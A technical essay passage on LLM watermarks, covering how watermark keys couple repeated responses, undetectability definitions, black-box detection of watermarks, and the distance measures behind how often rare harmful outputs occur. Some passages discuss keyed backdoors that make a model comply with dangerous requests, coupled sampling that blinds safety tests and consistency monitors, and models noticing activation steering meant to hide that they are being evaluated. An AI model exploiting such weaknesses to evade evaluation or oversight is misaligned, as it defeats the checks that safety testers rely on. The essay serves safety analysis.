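
With ten responses and full coupling, $\rho\kappa = 1$ and the factor is $1 + 9 = 10$. For "grey", the variance of the vote share would be $0.24/10 = 0.024$ if the responses were independent, but it is 0.24, the same as for a single response. Dividing $K$ by the factor gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent responses that would carry as much information, which here is $10/10 = 1$.

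Partial coupling is almost as damaging, because the effective sample size can never exceed $1/(\rho\kappa)$, however many responses the user requests. At $\rho\kappa = 0.5$, ten responses are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2. On the longer TriviaQA formats, the excess agreement averaged 85% with a fixed Gumbel-max key, which by the formula makes ten responses equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. With SynthID-Text it averaged 44%, which makes ten responses equivalent to about 2.0.

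An earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this. They generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, averaged the quality scores for each prompt, and measured the gap between the watermarked and unwatermarked averages. On translation, scored with the standard BLEU measure, the typical gap was 5.6 points with Gumbel-max, compared with 0.8 between two unwatermarked runs. If the 100 watermarked responses to each prompt were identical, the gap should be about $\sqrt{1.01/0.02} \approx 7$ times as large as between two unwatermarked runs, and it was 7.3 times as large. Repeated responses could therefore account for the gap, so it doesn't show that the watermark made translations worse.

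### Remedies and their cost in detection

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that developers at Meta designed because users might complain that pressing "regenerate" returns the same text. The watermark has two keys and chooses between them at random for each token, by default using the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The detector uses a weighted sum of the scores under both keys as a single test. vLLM offers this *dual-key routing* as an option.

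Drawing a key at random for each token makes long texts diverge quickly. Two responses use different keys at any given token 18% of the time, so there is an 86% chance that they do so at least once in ten tokens. But the responses converge again at a template funnel, where they both use the first key with probability 0.81 and both use the second with probability 0.01. The probability $\kappa$ that they share a key there is therefore 0.82, and even an equal split between the keys only lowers it to 0.5.

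In the vLLM experiment, default dual-key routing made the text of responses more varied, but many of the answers remained coupled. In TriviaQA's JSON format, 12% of requests returned ten identical responses under dual-key routing, compared with 99% under a single key. Yet majority-vote accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 54.4% under the single key and 59.3% without a watermark.

Sander and colleagues would have had difficulty detecting coupling between responses in their tests. They measured diversity by the overlap in wording between two responses to the same prompt, and a few different words early on are enough to reduce that overlap. They also had people compare 6,000 pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked answers, and 79% of the comparisons were ties. Coupling could not have affected this result because each pair contained only one watermarked answer.

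With a *key pool*, each response uses a single key drawn at random from $L$ keys, so two responses share a key with probability $1/L$. With 16 keys, ten responses at a funnel are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones. Giving each response in a request its own key removes collisions and achieves joint equality. The drawback is the multiple testing that Wu and colleagues describe. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1% with ten keys, the detector must raise its threshold from 2.33 standard deviations to 3.09.

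A *context history* keeps one key but shares the list of used contexts among all the responses to a request. The first response to reach a context uses the watermark there, and the others use ordinary randomness. This also achieves joint equality, but the ten responses have common phrases, which leaves fewer positions to watermark in each. In a test on GSM8K in JSON format, only 53% of the positions in a response carried the watermark.

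Guo and colleagues designed SOLO, another kind of context history, to reduce that competition. Its context combines the last two tokens with two earlier "anchors", one from the ten tokens before those two and one from the twenty tokens before that. Two responses often share their last four tokens but seldom share their last two tokens and both anchors. With SOLO, 68% of positions in the same test carried the watermark.

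SOLO assigns every token in the vocabulary a fixed pseudorandom number and picks the token with the lowest number in each stretch as the anchor. When someone edits the text, the same token usually remains the lowest. If the anchor were always the token exactly twenty places back, inserting one word would shift the anchors of the next twenty tokens. One insertion or deletion destroys SOLO's watermark at about 6 positions on average, compared with 27 for anchors at fixed distances.

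The table shows the tradeoffs of these remedies for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K in JSON format. The effective sample sizes assume that all ten responses meet at a funnel. The last column gives the share of watermarked responses that the detector finds at a 1% false positive rate.

| Scheme | Chance of shared random numbers, $\kappa$ | Effective size of ten responses | Responses detected |
|---|---|---|---|
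| One fixed key | 1 | 1.0 | 51.6% |
| Dual-key routing, 90/10 | 0.82 | 1.2 | not compared |
| Random key from a pool of 16 | 0.06 | 6.4 | 29.1% |
| Separate key for each response | 0 | 10 | 33.1% |
| Context history, four-token contexts | 0 | 10 | 28.6% |
| SOLO | 0 | 10 | 37.1% |

SOLO detected significantly more responses than separate keys in 21 of 26 combinations of model and task, and its majority-vote accuracy on TriviaQA stayed within 0.4 points of unwatermarked sampling on average. In the table, it still detected over a quarter fewer responses than the fixed key. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of these losses for the largest commercial models is unknown.

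SOLO's guarantee also covers only the responses to one request. If someone sends the same prompt in ten separate requests, each starts with an empty history and the same key, so the coupling returns. The same happens with separate keys if the first response to every request always gets the first key. A random pool still helps because each request draws its own key at random, but even a million requests would be equivalent to no more than 16 independent responses at a full funnel. Guo and colleagues leave a history across requests to future work. With such a history, once a common phrase had appeared in one user's response, no later response could carry the watermark on that phrase.

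### Quality, diversity and detection

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) explains why schemes that do best on per-response equality tend to do badly on variety. It treats a watermark as the solution to an optimisation problem. The key gives every token a score, a detector adds up the scores in a text, and the designer tries to make that sum as high as possible without distorting the model too much.

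A watermark's designer can limit distortion with a "hard" or a "soft" constraint. A hard constraint keeps the token probabilities close to the model's under every key, while a soft constraint applies only to the average over keys, as per-response equality does. Under a soft constraint, the designer can give the detector the strongest signal by putting all the probability on one token for each key, as long as the average still meets the constraint. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that the optimal watermarks with only soft constraints are deterministic, so the same prompt and key always produce the same text. These watermarks include Gumbel-max.

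A green list satisfies a hard constraint but fails per-response equality. However, with a bonus of 1, two responses in the same context agree only about 57% of the time, compared with 52% without a watermark and 100% with Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max is more faithful for someone who reads one response, but the green list may well be more faithful for someone who counts votes among many responses.

To test the trade-off, Gloaguen and colleagues adjusted several watermarks until each detected 95% of its texts at a 1% false positive rate. They then generated 100 responses to each of 100 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much the responses to the same prompt overlapped. They judged quality by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model. At equal detection strength, the schemes with better quality had less variety. Gumbel-max and a new scheme with a soft constraint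 had the best quality and particularly low variety.

A designer who wants both quality and variety has to accept weaker detection. Wu and colleagues built a watermark in which a setting, $\beta$, controls how far each key can shift the probabilities. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3 cut the translation gap from 1.2 BLEU points to 0.9, close to the 0.8 between two unwatermarked runs. On a text-generation task, the same change reduced the detection rate from 95% to 41% at a 1% false positive rate. SOLO makes a similar but better trade-off, since it preserves joint equality within a request exactly.

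### Missed failures and shared failures

Safety testers often send a dangerous prompt many times, because a model that refuses 98 times may comply on the 99th. If each response has a 2% chance of being harmful, a hundred independent responses have an 87% chance of including at least one harmful one. If a fixed key makes all hundred identical, that chance is only 2%. Finding no failures is then also much weaker evidence of safety. A hundred independent responses without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, but a hundred identical ones count as a single response, which only puts it below 95%.

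Guo and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of ten responses is correct. With a fixed key, that chance fell by 8.2 points on average and by as much as 21.9 points. The same calculation applies when the rare response is harmful rather than correct.

If users send exactly the tested prompt and the company keeps the same key and settings, a harmful response that the key kept from appearing in the tests will not appear for users either. But it can appear if the company replaces the key, or if users phrase the request slightly differently, which alters the model's probabilities. This can happen even though the testers seemed to have had a hundred chances to find the response.

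Coupling also weakens safeguards that treat disagreement as a warning. One method of catching invented facts samples several answers to a question and flags it if their meanings differ. On TriviaQA, a fixed key lowered this method's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 27.8 points, on the same scale as the vote-share results. A monitor that asks a model for ten verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" in a fixed format could have the same weakness, because the words before the verdict form a funnel, and ten "safe" verdicts might then provide no more evidence than one.

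In deployment, coupling changes how failures cluster. If a company's agent handles 1,000 identical refund requests, with a 1% chance of a wrong decision on each, independent responses should produce about ten mistakes, give or take three, and almost never none. With full coupling, the average is still ten, but 99% of keys produce no mistakes and 1% produce a thousand. Retrying doesn't help if the software repeats the same choice, and a filter that regenerates blocked text could get the same text again.

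Real requests are seldom identical, so clusters this extreme should be rare, but error rates that depend on the key already appear in watermark detection. Guo and colleagues ran detectors set to a nominal false positive rate of 1% on unwatermarked text. The actual rate ranged from 0.28% to 6.68% across schemes, formats and keys. The false positive rate averaged over keys equals the nominal rate, but texts that share a template also share any error a particular key produces on that template.

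Whether clustering makes things worse depends on how the company deals with mistakes. If each wrong refund costs the same to put right, the expected cost doesn't change. But a support team that can correct fifty wrong refunds a day could handle ten scattered mistakes but not a thousand at once. It would also have had no early warning, because the fault produces no mistakes under most other keys.

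## Which observers could tell the difference

Neither of the two people who asked about the weather could detect the watermark alone, because each got "grey" with the right probability. The coupling between their answers shows only when they compare them. Whether an observer can detect an intervention therefore depends on how many responses they have, how much computation they can do and what they know, especially whether they know the key.

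*Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a watermark as *n-shot undetectable* for a prompt if any $n$ responses to it have the same joint distribution with the watermark as without it. Per-response equality is the one-shot case. The paper's toy example is a service that should return a random bit each time but always returns the key, which is itself a random bit. A user can't detect this from one request, but ten requests return the same bit ten times, which would happen with probability 1/512 if each bit were drawn independently.

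This definition puts no limit on the observer's computing power, but it fixes the prompt. Real users change their prompts in the light of earlier answers, and someone hunting for a watermark would do so deliberately. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, allow for this. They imagine a program $D$ that can send any prompts it likes to two systems. One is always the reference system $M$. The other is either $M$ again or the watermarked system $W_k$, and $D$ answers 1 or 0 to guess which. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient $D$,

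$$\Big|\Pr\big[D^{M,M} = 1\big] - \Pr_k\big[D^{M,W_k} = 1\big]\Big| \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the security parameter, roughly the key length in bits. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $\lambda$, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $\lambda$, as $2^{-\lambda}$ does.

The limit on the observer's computing power is unavoidable. Christ and colleagues prove that an observer with unlimited time can detect any useful watermark by trying every key. For a 128-bit key and a detector that nearly always works, the observer in their proof needs only about 2,600 responses but must search through $2^{128}$ keys.

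### Seeding a watermark from the text

The Gumbel-max rule fails this definition because a four-token context can recur at any time. Christ and colleagues instead take their seed from an opening long enough to be practically unique. They measure it by its *empirical entropy*, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the text the model actually produced. "Grey" adds 0.74 bits and "overcast" adds 1.32. In the basic version of the scheme:

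1. The software samples with ordinary randomness and adds up the bits.
2. When the total reaches $\lambda$, it fixes the text so far as the seed $r$.
3. For each later position $i$, it computes a pseudorandom number from the key, $r$ and $i$, and uses that number to make the next choice.
4. The detector doesn't know where the seed ends, so it tries every possible opening and checks whether the rest of the text fits the key unusually well.

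The chance that a new response has the same seed as any of the $t-1$ earlier responses is at most $(t-1)\,2^{-\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 128$, the chance of any match among a trillion responses is below $2 \times 10^{-15}$. If no seeds match, the software never reuses a random number, so the responses look independent to anyone who can't break the pseudorandom function. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and that is a standard but unproved assumption.

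The watermark is weak as a result. The software needs about 130 choices as open as the one between "grey" and "overcast" before it can begin marking. Detection takes much more text. The scheme encodes tokens as strings of bits, about 17 per token for GPT-4's vocabulary. If each token carries one bit of entropy and $\lambda = 128$, the expected score doesn't reach the detector's threshold until the text is over half a million tokens long. A practical version would need a lower threshold, which would produce more false positives.

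The scheme also needs long unedited passages. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, describe later undetectable schemes that survive edits. Their own scheme tolerates random replacement of nearly half the tokens, even if only a constant fraction of tokens carry at least one bit of entropy. It relies on a stronger assumption, that certain noisy equations are hard to solve.

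### From undetectability to equal scores

Hu and colleagues reason that if a watermark made text worse, someone could detect it from the drop in quality, so an undetectable watermark can't make text worse. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. No efficient observer without the key can tell the two systems apart with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$.
2. The evaluation is efficient, including the choice of prompts and the grading.
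3. The evaluation doesn't use the key.
4. The evaluation depends only on the responses.

The expected scores of the two systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a benchmark gave the reference system 0.80 on average and the watermarked system 0.75. An observer could run the benchmark on an unknown system and answer "reference" with a probability equal to the score. The observer would give that answer 80% of the time for the reference system and 75% of the time for the watermarked system, an advantage of 0.05. If $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.05, premise 1 is false.

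Per-response equality keeps the average score of single responses the same, but this argument also covers scores that depend on many responses, such as the accuracy of a majority vote or the chance that one reply in a hundred is harmful. It holds for almost every individual key, because if even 1% of keys noticeably lowered a score, an observer could detect them by running the evaluation repeatedly on both systems. A company with an undetectable watermark can therefore draw one key and keep it without worrying that this key makes the model refuse more often.

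**The key must be secret.** The watermark is designed so that the key's owner can tell the two systems apart. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) extend undetectable watermarks so that the owner can trace a reply to the account that requested it, even if the reply seems unchanged to its reader. If the owner publishes the key, anyone can run the detector. Christ and colleagues point out that quality still doesn't suffer, provided that the definition of quality doesn't depend on the key. Their argument wouldn't cover a grader that uses the detector to mark down AI-generated text.

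**The response must have enough entropy.** Improbable responses hide a watermark because nobody sees them twice, but users can count common ones. If a response has probability 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits, a hundred thousand requests should produce it about 100 times, give or take 10, so a watermark that doubled its frequency would be obvious. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks a non-negligible share of responses with at most $t$ bits, an observer can detect it with a number of queries exponential in $t$, which is practical when $t$ is small.

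Their own scheme leaves short responses unmarked, so these keep the reference distribution exactly. If the interface lets users supply the beginning of a reply, they can therefore assemble a long text with no watermark by requesting each token separately.

**The property must be efficiently checkable.** Suppose a system with an undetectable watermark is also made to comply with any request, however dangerous, if the prompt contains the key. Nobody is likely to guess a 128-bit key, so the system still meets the definition and scores practically the same as before on any feasible evaluation run without the key. Yet the statement "no prompt makes this system help with a bioweapon" is now false, even if it is true of the reference system, and nobody can check it by trying every prompt. Christ and colleagues cite earlier research that used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors in neural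 networks, so the danger isn't purely hypothetical. Undetectability therefore lets a company carry over its test results, but not claims about all possible prompts.

**The evaluation must depend only on the responses.** The proofs cover the text of the responses but not, for example, the time taken to generate it. On a model with 27 billion parameters, Sander and colleagues measured the sampling step at 0.63 milliseconds per token with SynthID-Text and 0.39 without a watermark. The difference is small, since the rest of the computation took about 62 milliseconds.

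### A human reader

Under per-response equality, someone who reads a single response can't do better than chance, on average, at telling whether the intervention was used, so a study with human readers mainly tests the software.

Sander and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 6,000 pairs of answers for TextSeal. The watermarked answer won 643 times, lost 620 times, and tied the rest. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +1.4 percentage points of all pairs. This is good evidence that any average preference among such readers is small.

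Readers' acceptance of a text is weak evidence that the distribution is unchanged. They would probably also accept a text with a strong green-list watermark, because they cannot tell which tokens are green without the key.

Readers can also miss faults that matter. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen 3.5-27B solved 93.3% with the TextSeal watermark and 97.0% without it, at a temperature of 0.6. On the problems where only the watermarked version failed, its code used the type `List` without importing it. A person skimming the function could easily overlook the missing import, but the program won't run without it. The gap is only about six problems, and Sander and colleagues attribute such differences to ordinary variation between seeds and keys.

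### A user who sends many prompts

A user with an account and a few dollars can find out much more. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) classes both green lists and Gumbel-max as detectable under the cryptographic definition. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues present tests that work in practice for someone who controls only the prompt, sees only the text and has no unwatermarked copy of the model. Each test checks for a pattern that an unwatermarked model shouldn't produce.

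To find a green list, the tester asks the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence has an opening such as "I bought", followed by a repeated digit. Changing the digit changes which fruits are green, but changing the opening does not. An ordinary model may have a favourite fruit, but its preference shouldn't depend strongly on the digit. The test collects 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten openings and nine digits.

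Some watermarks use a long secret list of random numbers and start each response at a random place in it, like Monopoly players who start at a random digit of pi. With $N$ starting places, a prompt can have at most $N$ different responses, and $n$ requests should produce

$$N\Big[1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^{n}\Big]$$

distinct ones on average. The tester asks 1,000 times for a continuation of "This is the story of". At 50 tokens, an ordinary model should give 1,000 different texts. With 2,048 starting places, the formula gives about 791.

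Watermarks with a context history, which Hu and colleagues use to achieve n-shot undetectability, need a different test. It relies on the company clearing the history from time to time, which it must do to keep the watermark from fading. The tester asks the model to repeat a random string and then pick one of two fruits. The first request puts the string into the history, so the next 75 picks follow the model's true probabilities. The history that removes coupling between responses thus also gives the tester the unwatermarked comparison they lacked. The tester then makes 75 more requests, waiting for the history to clear before each one, and these picks follow the watermarked probabilities. If the fruits were about equally popular in the first batch and one dominates the second, the model has a watermark.

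In the main results, on Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models, the median p-value fell below 0.05 whenever the test matched the type of watermark, and never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate the average cost at GPT-4o's prices to be below $3 for the green-list test, $0.30 for the fixed-list test and $0.10 for the history test.

Gloaguen and colleagues found no evidence of these watermarks in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, where the lowest of nine p-values was 0.135. This result doesn't rule out other kinds of watermark, and it predates the one Anthropic announced in 2026. They report that their approach also extends to SynthID-Text, so users may well be able to detect Claude's current watermark. Anthropic's restrictions on temperature wouldn't prevent this, because users only need to control the prompt to run the tests.

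Detecting a watermark is not evidence that it lowers quality, since per-response equality may still hold. But a company with a detectable watermark can't use the reduction argument, so it needs separate evidence for scores that depend on several responses. It could switch to an undetectable scheme, but Gloaguen and colleagues judge the one by Christ and colleagues not yet practically viable. They also tried a version of Gumbel-max that adopts that scheme's use of entropy, and found it harder for outsiders to detect but weaker as a watermark.

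### A model trained on the outputs

Another way to extract a pattern from a watermarked system's responses is *distillation*, which trains one model, the *student*, to imitate another model's text. Suppose the company's key always produces "grey" after "the weather was cold and". A training set collected from that system then has "grey" there every time. Under per-response equality, 40% of keys produce "overcast" there, but the data come from only one key. The student learns to prefer "grey" in that context, along with thousands of similar habits, without learning the key.

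Sander and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter teacher model and a 3-billion-parameter student. The teacher generated step-by-step solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems with each of three watermarks (Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text) and without a watermark. They kept the solutions that passed their quality checks and trained a separate student on each set. They then ran each student on its own training texts, recorded the token to which it gave the highest probability at every position, and compared these predictions with the watermark key.

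All three watermarks had carried over to the students. For TextSeal, the p-value was $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$ when the test gave uncertain positions more weight, and about $10^{-84}$ when it weighted all positions equally. The test scored only the first occurrence of a context within each text, to prevent copying from inflating the result. It relied on the key and on the student's own training texts, so it doesn't show that someone without them could find the pattern in the student's new writing.

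An ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the pattern. The three students scored between 75.2% and 79.9% on GSM8K, compared with 75.5% for the student of the unwatermarked teacher and 64.5% before training. Sander and colleagues found no significant change due to watermarking.

An observer without the key could see a difference in the teacher's own output. Only 39.8% of its solutions passed the quality checks under Gumbel-max, compared with 48.0% without a watermark, 47.0% with TextSeal and 48.2% with SynthID-Text. Repetitive loops are a likely cause, because the checks rejected texts that repeated a long passage three times, and the main experiments didn't mask repeated contexts.

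A company that trains its next model on its own watermarked text could therefore build one key's preferences into the weights, where they would remain after the company changed the key or switched off the watermark. An undetectable scheme would largely prevent this. Training a student model and testing it is an efficient procedure, so nobody without the key could distinguish a student of the watermarked system from a student of the reference system.

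### The steered model itself

Steering alters the computation that produces the model's probabilities, unlike a monitoring hook or a watermark. Because later layers process the altered activations, the model itself may be able to report the change.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, first released in 2025, in which Lindsey injected the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and measured the effect on what the model reported about its own state. The model sometimes reported an injected concept and named it correctly. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 flagged the injection in about 20% of trials, and less sophisticated models did much worse. VentureBeat adds that this rate was under optimal conditions and that the models often made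 up details.

A success rate of one in five is low for a single trial, but a steered model usually produces many responses. If each response gave an independent 20% chance of detection, ten responses would give an 89% chance of at least one detection. A report is also stronger evidence of an injection if the model rarely raises false alarms when nobody has injected anything.

Mahowald (2026) replicated the detection experiment in large open models and found that the models could report an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. So a model that misnames the concept may still have detected the steering.

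This matters for safety tests that use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic used such a method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction associated with awareness of evaluation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argued that the method would be unconvincing if models can detect the subtraction, but doubted that they were yet good enough at introspection for this to make a huge difference. The injection experiments don't settle whether models detect a subtracted direction as readily as an added one, and the 20% figure comes from models released in 2025. If a model can tell that someone has altered its activations, that would be enough to undermine the test, even if it can't tell which direction was removed, because ordinary users of Claude can't make such changes.

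## Small differences and rare events

Steering, green lists and many serving faults all change the response distribution, so none of them can meet a standard of exact equality. A company that still wants to call behaviour practically unchanged has to state how large the change is and what a change of that size rules out. On some common measures, a small value rules out few changes in how often rare, serious outputs occur.

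### Three measures of difference

For a given prompt, let $P$ be the response distribution of the reference system and $Q$ the distribution with the intervention. The *total variation distance* between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)| = \max_E |P(E)-Q(E)|.$$

An event $E$ is any set of responses, such as all those with working instructions for a weapon. If an intervention lowers the probability of "grey" from 0.6 to 0.599 and raises that of "overcast" from 0.4 to 0.401, the distance is 0.001. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives two practical interpretations of this distance. The random draws of the two systems can be paired so that they produce identical responses 99.9% of the time. Someone who sees one response from a system chosen by coin flip can guess which system wrote it with at most 50.05%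 accuracy.

The *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the factor by which the intervention changed each response's probability:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

In the weather example it is about 0.000002. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, because $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{D/2}$, but the reverse is false. For example, the KL divergence is infinite if the intervention gives any probability to a response the reference system never produces.

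A *ratio bound* limits the factor itself:

$$Q(E) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(E) \quad \text{for every event } E.$$

The idea comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from personal data. It requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, up or down. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses a one-sided version to limit how much more likely a model is to reproduce a text than a model that never saw it. The paper proves that a bound on every single response also holds for any event, by adding up the probabilities of the responses in the event. In the weather example, the largest factor is 0.401/0.4, or 1.0025.

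Now suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability one in a million and a harmless one otherwise. An intervention can move the same 0.001 of probability from the harmless response to the harmful one.

| | "Overcast" rises from 0.4 to 0.401 | Harmful response rises from 0.000001 to 0.001001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence | 0.000002 | 0.0059 |
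| Largest factor | 1.0025 | 1,001 |

Total variation distance gives only an additive guarantee, $Q(E) \le P(E) + \mathrm{TV}$. If the distance is 0.001, an event with probability 0.4 can rise to at most 0.401, but a harmful response with probability one in a million could become about a thousand times more likely. A ratio bound of 1.0025 would set the same limit on the first event and keep the harmful response to at most 1.0025 in a million.

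KL divergence lies in between. It is nearly 3,000 times larger in the second column than in the first, so a strict limit would detect the change. But even a limit of 0.0001 would allow the harmful response to become about 38 times more likely.

Ratio bounds are hard to meet, and people often relax them to $Q(E) \le e^{\varepsilon}P(E) + \delta$. The small term $\delta$ brings the problem back unless it is well below the probability of the rare event. (Total variation distance is the case where $\varepsilon = 0$.) *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) offers a compromise, a family of divergences $D_\alpha$ with an order $\alpha > 1$, for which

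$$Q(E) \le \big(e^{D_\alpha(Q\|P)}\,P(E)\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

When the divergence is near zero, this inequality at order 2 guarantees only that the probability of a one-in-a-million event stays below about one in a thousand. At order 11, the bound tightens to about 3.5 in a million.

Even a strict ratio bound does not guarantee safety, because it only compares two systems. Vyas and colleagues point out that if a user pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the model that was never trained on the text will also reproduce it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' criterion and still enable verbatim copying.

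### From tokens to whole responses

Engineers usually measure differences one token at a time, and small ones add up. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, prove that

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{TV}(P_t,Q_t)\Big],$$

where $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the two systems' probabilities for token $t$, given the text so far. If each token's distance is at most 0.0001, a response of 2,000 tokens can therefore differ by up to 0.2. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) has a short proof of the same kind of bound. Imagine a chain of hybrid systems, in which the first $k$ tokens come from one system and the rest from the other. Neighbours in the chain differ in how they choose a single token, so each step adds at most 0.0001, and it takes 2,000 steps to get from one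 end to the other.

Some interventions come close to this limit. Suppose an intervention has a 0.0001 chance at every token of writing a symbol that the reference system never uses. Then $1 - 0.9999^{2000}$, or 18%, of 2,000-token responses contain the symbol. Suppose instead that it moves 0.0001 of probability from "grey" to "overcast" at 2,000 separate choices. The distance per token is the same, but the distance for the whole response is below 0.005.

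The second figure comes from the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim Q}\big[D(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)\big].$$

Each weather choice contributes about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ to the KL divergence, so 2,000 of them contribute 0.00004, and the square-root inequality then gives a total variation distance of at most 0.0046. Total variation distances don't add in this way, and Price and colleagues think this is largely why practitioners measure KL divergence instead. Ratio bounds multiply, so a factor of 1.0001 per token becomes 1.22 over 2,000 tokens, which is tolerable, but a factor of 1.01 becomes more than 400 million.

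Unintended differences can also grow large. Price and colleagues compared two serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, running identical weights of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They sampled 512 responses from each and replayed every response through both engines to record the probability of each token. At 500 tokens, the total variation distance between the engines was 0.586, enough to identify the engine from a single response 79% of the time. About half of the distance came from responses containing a token that one engine's top-20 cut-off had excluded. The result depends heavily on serving conditions. When they rescored the same responses in batches of different sizes, the estimate fell to 0.363 or 0.423.

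This makes total variation distance an awkward standard for whole responses. These two engines differ by far more than 0.001 when running the same model, yet a limit of 0.001 would still allow a rare harm to become a thousand times more common.

### Rare events at deployment scale

An event with a probability of one in a million happens about a thousand times in a billion responses. If an intervention adds 0.001 to that probability, the event happens about a million times. Language models now receive billions of queries a day, so both counts are realistic.

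Safety training makes undesirable outputs harder to detect. As Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, freshly trained models often produce such outputs, and later training makes them so rare that a test of ordinary size is unlikely to find them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, for which plain sampling is infeasible.

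Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such events from small tests. They start from a query's *elicitation probability* $p_i$, the chance that one sampled response to query $i$ shows the unwanted behaviour. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ queries is then

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, which a small test set may not include. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. They transform the probabilities to a scale on which the tail is roughly a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest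 values in the test set, and extend it.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful response among as many as 500,000, they were typically off by a factor of about 20. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 300. A factor of 20 is a large error, but a test that only counted failures would often have found none.

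Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one harmful sentence, and the deployments were simulations. The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, but determined attackers will send ones that don't. The forecast applies to the system that was tested, so a forecast made without an intervention may not hold once the intervention is added. Under a ratio bound of 1.0025, the forecast risk rises by at most 0.25%. With a total variation distance of 0.001 on each prompt, the chance of at least one harmful response in 100,000 could approach certainty.

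Later work found rare failures in models that look safe on a single try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' training. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

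The larger figures probably include some mistakes by the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. But the models differed widely under the same judge, so a constant false-alarm rate can't explain all the results.

### Random and systematic changes

A critic could reasonably say that worst-case distances are too strict, because they make even rounding errors look dangerous. The thousandfold increase happens only if all the probability that an intervention shifts lands on one harmful event, and nobody designs a watermark or a faster serving engine to do that.

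The critic is right about random perturbations. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying numbers of other requests. The rounding noise in the tokens' scores was about the same size for likely and unlikely tokens, but probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely moved. The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains why. If a token's score $z$ changes slightly, its probability $p$ changes at the rate

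$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p),$$

so an error of 0.01 in the score of a one-in-a-million token makes it about 1.01 in a million. Random noise of this kind behaves much as if it obeyed a ratio bound. Its errors also partly cancel over a long response. With independent errors of 0.01 at each of 2,000 tokens, the typical total is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{2000} \approx 0.45$, which changes the probability of a particular response by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

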